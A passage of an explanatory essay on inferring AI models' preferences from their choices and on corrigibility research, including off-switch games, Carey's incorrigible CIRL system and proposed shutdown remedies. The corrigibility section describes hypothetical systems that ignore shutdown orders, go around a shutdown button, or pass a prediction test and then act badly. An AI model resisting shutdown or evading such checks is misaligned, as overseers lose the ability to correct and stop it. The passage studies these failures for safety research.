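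Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured the difference in medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked four models for the probability that a patient was ill, then separately asked them to classify the patient as ill or not ill, or to defer. They used the probabilities and decisions to estimate how heavily each model weighted a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

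Suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it can't defer, it should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness p satisfies 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. A researcher can infer the ratio from the observed threshold only if they know the model's beliefs. A model that treats both errors as equally bad, but wrongly believes that a 20% risk is a 50% risk, would have the same threshold.

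The estimated costs reproduced 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked directly reproduced only 24% to 58%. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 82% and 24%. But the estimated costs changed when the researchers put a probability in the prompt, even if it was the model's own estimate. The models then deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. Random errors in the reported probabilities barely affected the estimated costs, though a consistent bias could still distort them.

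Strategic situations add another source of error because a model's choice also depends on what it expects others to do and how far ahead it plans. Suppose a model fishing from a shared lake takes an extra fish now, although this means three fewer fish next season. A researcher who assumes the model planned ahead would infer that it cares little about the future, but it may not have considered next season.

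*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with planning, discounting and random error. It tests language models in three games where individual and group interests conflict. Preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play, but a decision model fitted to one game still helped predict play in the others. Prediction across games is better evidence of a lasting disposition than a good fit to one game. However, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people implies, choices cannot separate goals from limitations without assumptions about how the limitations work.

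*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) separates the first and fourth claims most clearly. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94% of held-out choices correctly. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. If the utilities worked as motives, the models should have done better work when the outcome was one they ranked high.

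Promising a higher-ranked outcome did not measurably improve the models' work. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models were able to do better, since a direct appeal to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. Consequences stated in the prompt could also affect the work. When winning would fund something clearly harmful, the model's work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated consequence.

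The models may still have values despite these results. They might choose a preferred outcome when given control over it, yet not work harder for a sponsor's promise. But this experiment gives no sign that the models wanted these outcomes, and a researcher who had stopped at the 94% accuracy could easily have concluded that they did.

### When a system becomes certain of the wrong goal

Some researchers propose building systems that remain uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a person and a system work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the system treats the person's actions as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such a system can have a reason to let the person switch it off, because an order to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad.

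This reason holds only while the relevant uncertainty remains. When a Bayesian system's assumptions are wrong, its beliefs generally concentrate where maximum likelihood would converge, so it can become almost certain of a wrong reward.

Suppose an assistant learning from the 70/30 population starts with two equally likely hypotheses: everybody values the new option at +0.5, or everybody values it at −0.5. Each vote for the option multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e^0.5, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 comparisons, votes for the option lead by about 343, so the odds are about e^171, or more than 10^74 to 1. The assistant has almost ruled out the second hypothesis, which has the correct average utility. If it then receives an order to stop that it considers 99 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, the odds of the first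 still exceed 10^72 to 1.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for this kind of game. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so the risky action looks better whatever θ is.

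Without a way to stop the system, the person can expect at most

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button after the risky choice doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey. An order can teach it about θ, but the faulty system expects to gain by continuing for either value of θ. The true reward is not among the possibilities it considers, so no order can make it stop. Carey then examines several remedies:

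| Remedy | What the faulty system does | Expected result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Force the system to obey shutdown orders | Stops | 0.9 with suitable orders |
| The same, but the system can avoid the button | Goes around it | Negative |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working system | 0 |
| Make shutdown worth as much as continuing, with avoidance slightly costly | Goes to the button and stops | Positive |
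| The same, with avoidance slightly profitable | Goes around the button | Negative |

The last two rows show how fragile the compensation is, because a tiny change in the cost of avoiding the button reverses the result.

One reply from defenders of assistance games is that disobedience can be useful when people make mistakes. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that a system with correct beliefs about the reward does not lower the expected reward when it disobeys a person's orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the way these systems learn from shutdown orders is an advantage or a flaw. Carey accepts the theorem but points out that a shutdown button is mainly for cases where the system's beliefs are wrong.

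Milli and colleagues also proposed that the system follow orders for a while, test whether its model predicts them accurately, and defer permanently if it doesn't. This check would catch many errors, but Carey gives a case it would miss. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action. The system has passed a test of the first of the four claims and treats that as evidence for the second.

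Another reply is to let the system consider more possibilities. In the 70/30 example, the assistant could consider both the true, divided population and one in which everybody values the option at +0.069. Both produce the same anonymous votes, so if they start out equally likely, they stay equally likely no matter how many votes arrive. The assistant would remain uncertain whether average utility is positive, and an order to stop could still change its decision. Carey objects that nobody can include every possibility that might matter, because exact reasoning about all of them is intractable and approximations introduce their own errors.

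Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to disable it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports keeping safety separate from the learned reward. It proves that no agent maximising a single reward function can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. It proposes separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, so the task reward counts only after the system has satisfied the safety rewards. Carey's games are deliberately simple and don't show how often such failures would occur, but a system designed to defer when uncertain most needs separate safety protection when it is confidently wrong.

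### Do the differences matter?

Several results support the view that differences between methods are usually small enough to ignore. Under favourable conditions, a small error in a behaviour model guarantees a small error in the reward. The inconsistency in the Chatbot Arena votes was tiny, the language models' broad rankings held when the context changed, and preferences fitted to one game helped to predict another. For a coarse question, such as whether a model generally prefers saving lives to receiving a parrot, most reasonable methods will probably agree.

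The view is harder to defend when a decision depends on how much of one goal to give up for another, when options are nearly tied, or when a minority has a lot at stake. Training can also turn a small difference between rewards into a large difference between policies. Anyone who wants to ignore the differences should therefore show that they are small for the decision at hand, and an average error is not enough to show this.

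A second view is that there is no single learned goal. Trhlik and colleagues describe language models' preferences as a family of stances that vary with context. Mahajan and colleagues' results fit this view, since many models answered "depends" when allowed to, and a forced choice hides that answer. If so, a model has no single true exchange rate between lives in two countries, because the rate varies with context.

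However, a model writing a video script may be predicting what the presenter would say, so its choices could change even if its own priorities don't. The broad order of priorities that holds across contexts also needs an explanation. The evidence so far is stronger against a single precise utility function than against stable general priorities. Researchers can state which comparisons stay the same across contexts and give a range for the rest.

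On a third view, the choice of target is a moral or political decision, and developers should make it openly. People disagree about whether average utility gives too much weight to a few intense preferences, and testing a reward model can't resolve that disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues show one way to make the choice explicit: they changed a language model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data.

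Critics can object that simulated citizens did not consent to anything, and that somebody still had to choose a US population and a rule for combining its views. An open process would at least let people challenge those choices. But it would not make the resulting estimate accurate if developers then trained the system on feedback that cannot identify the chosen target.
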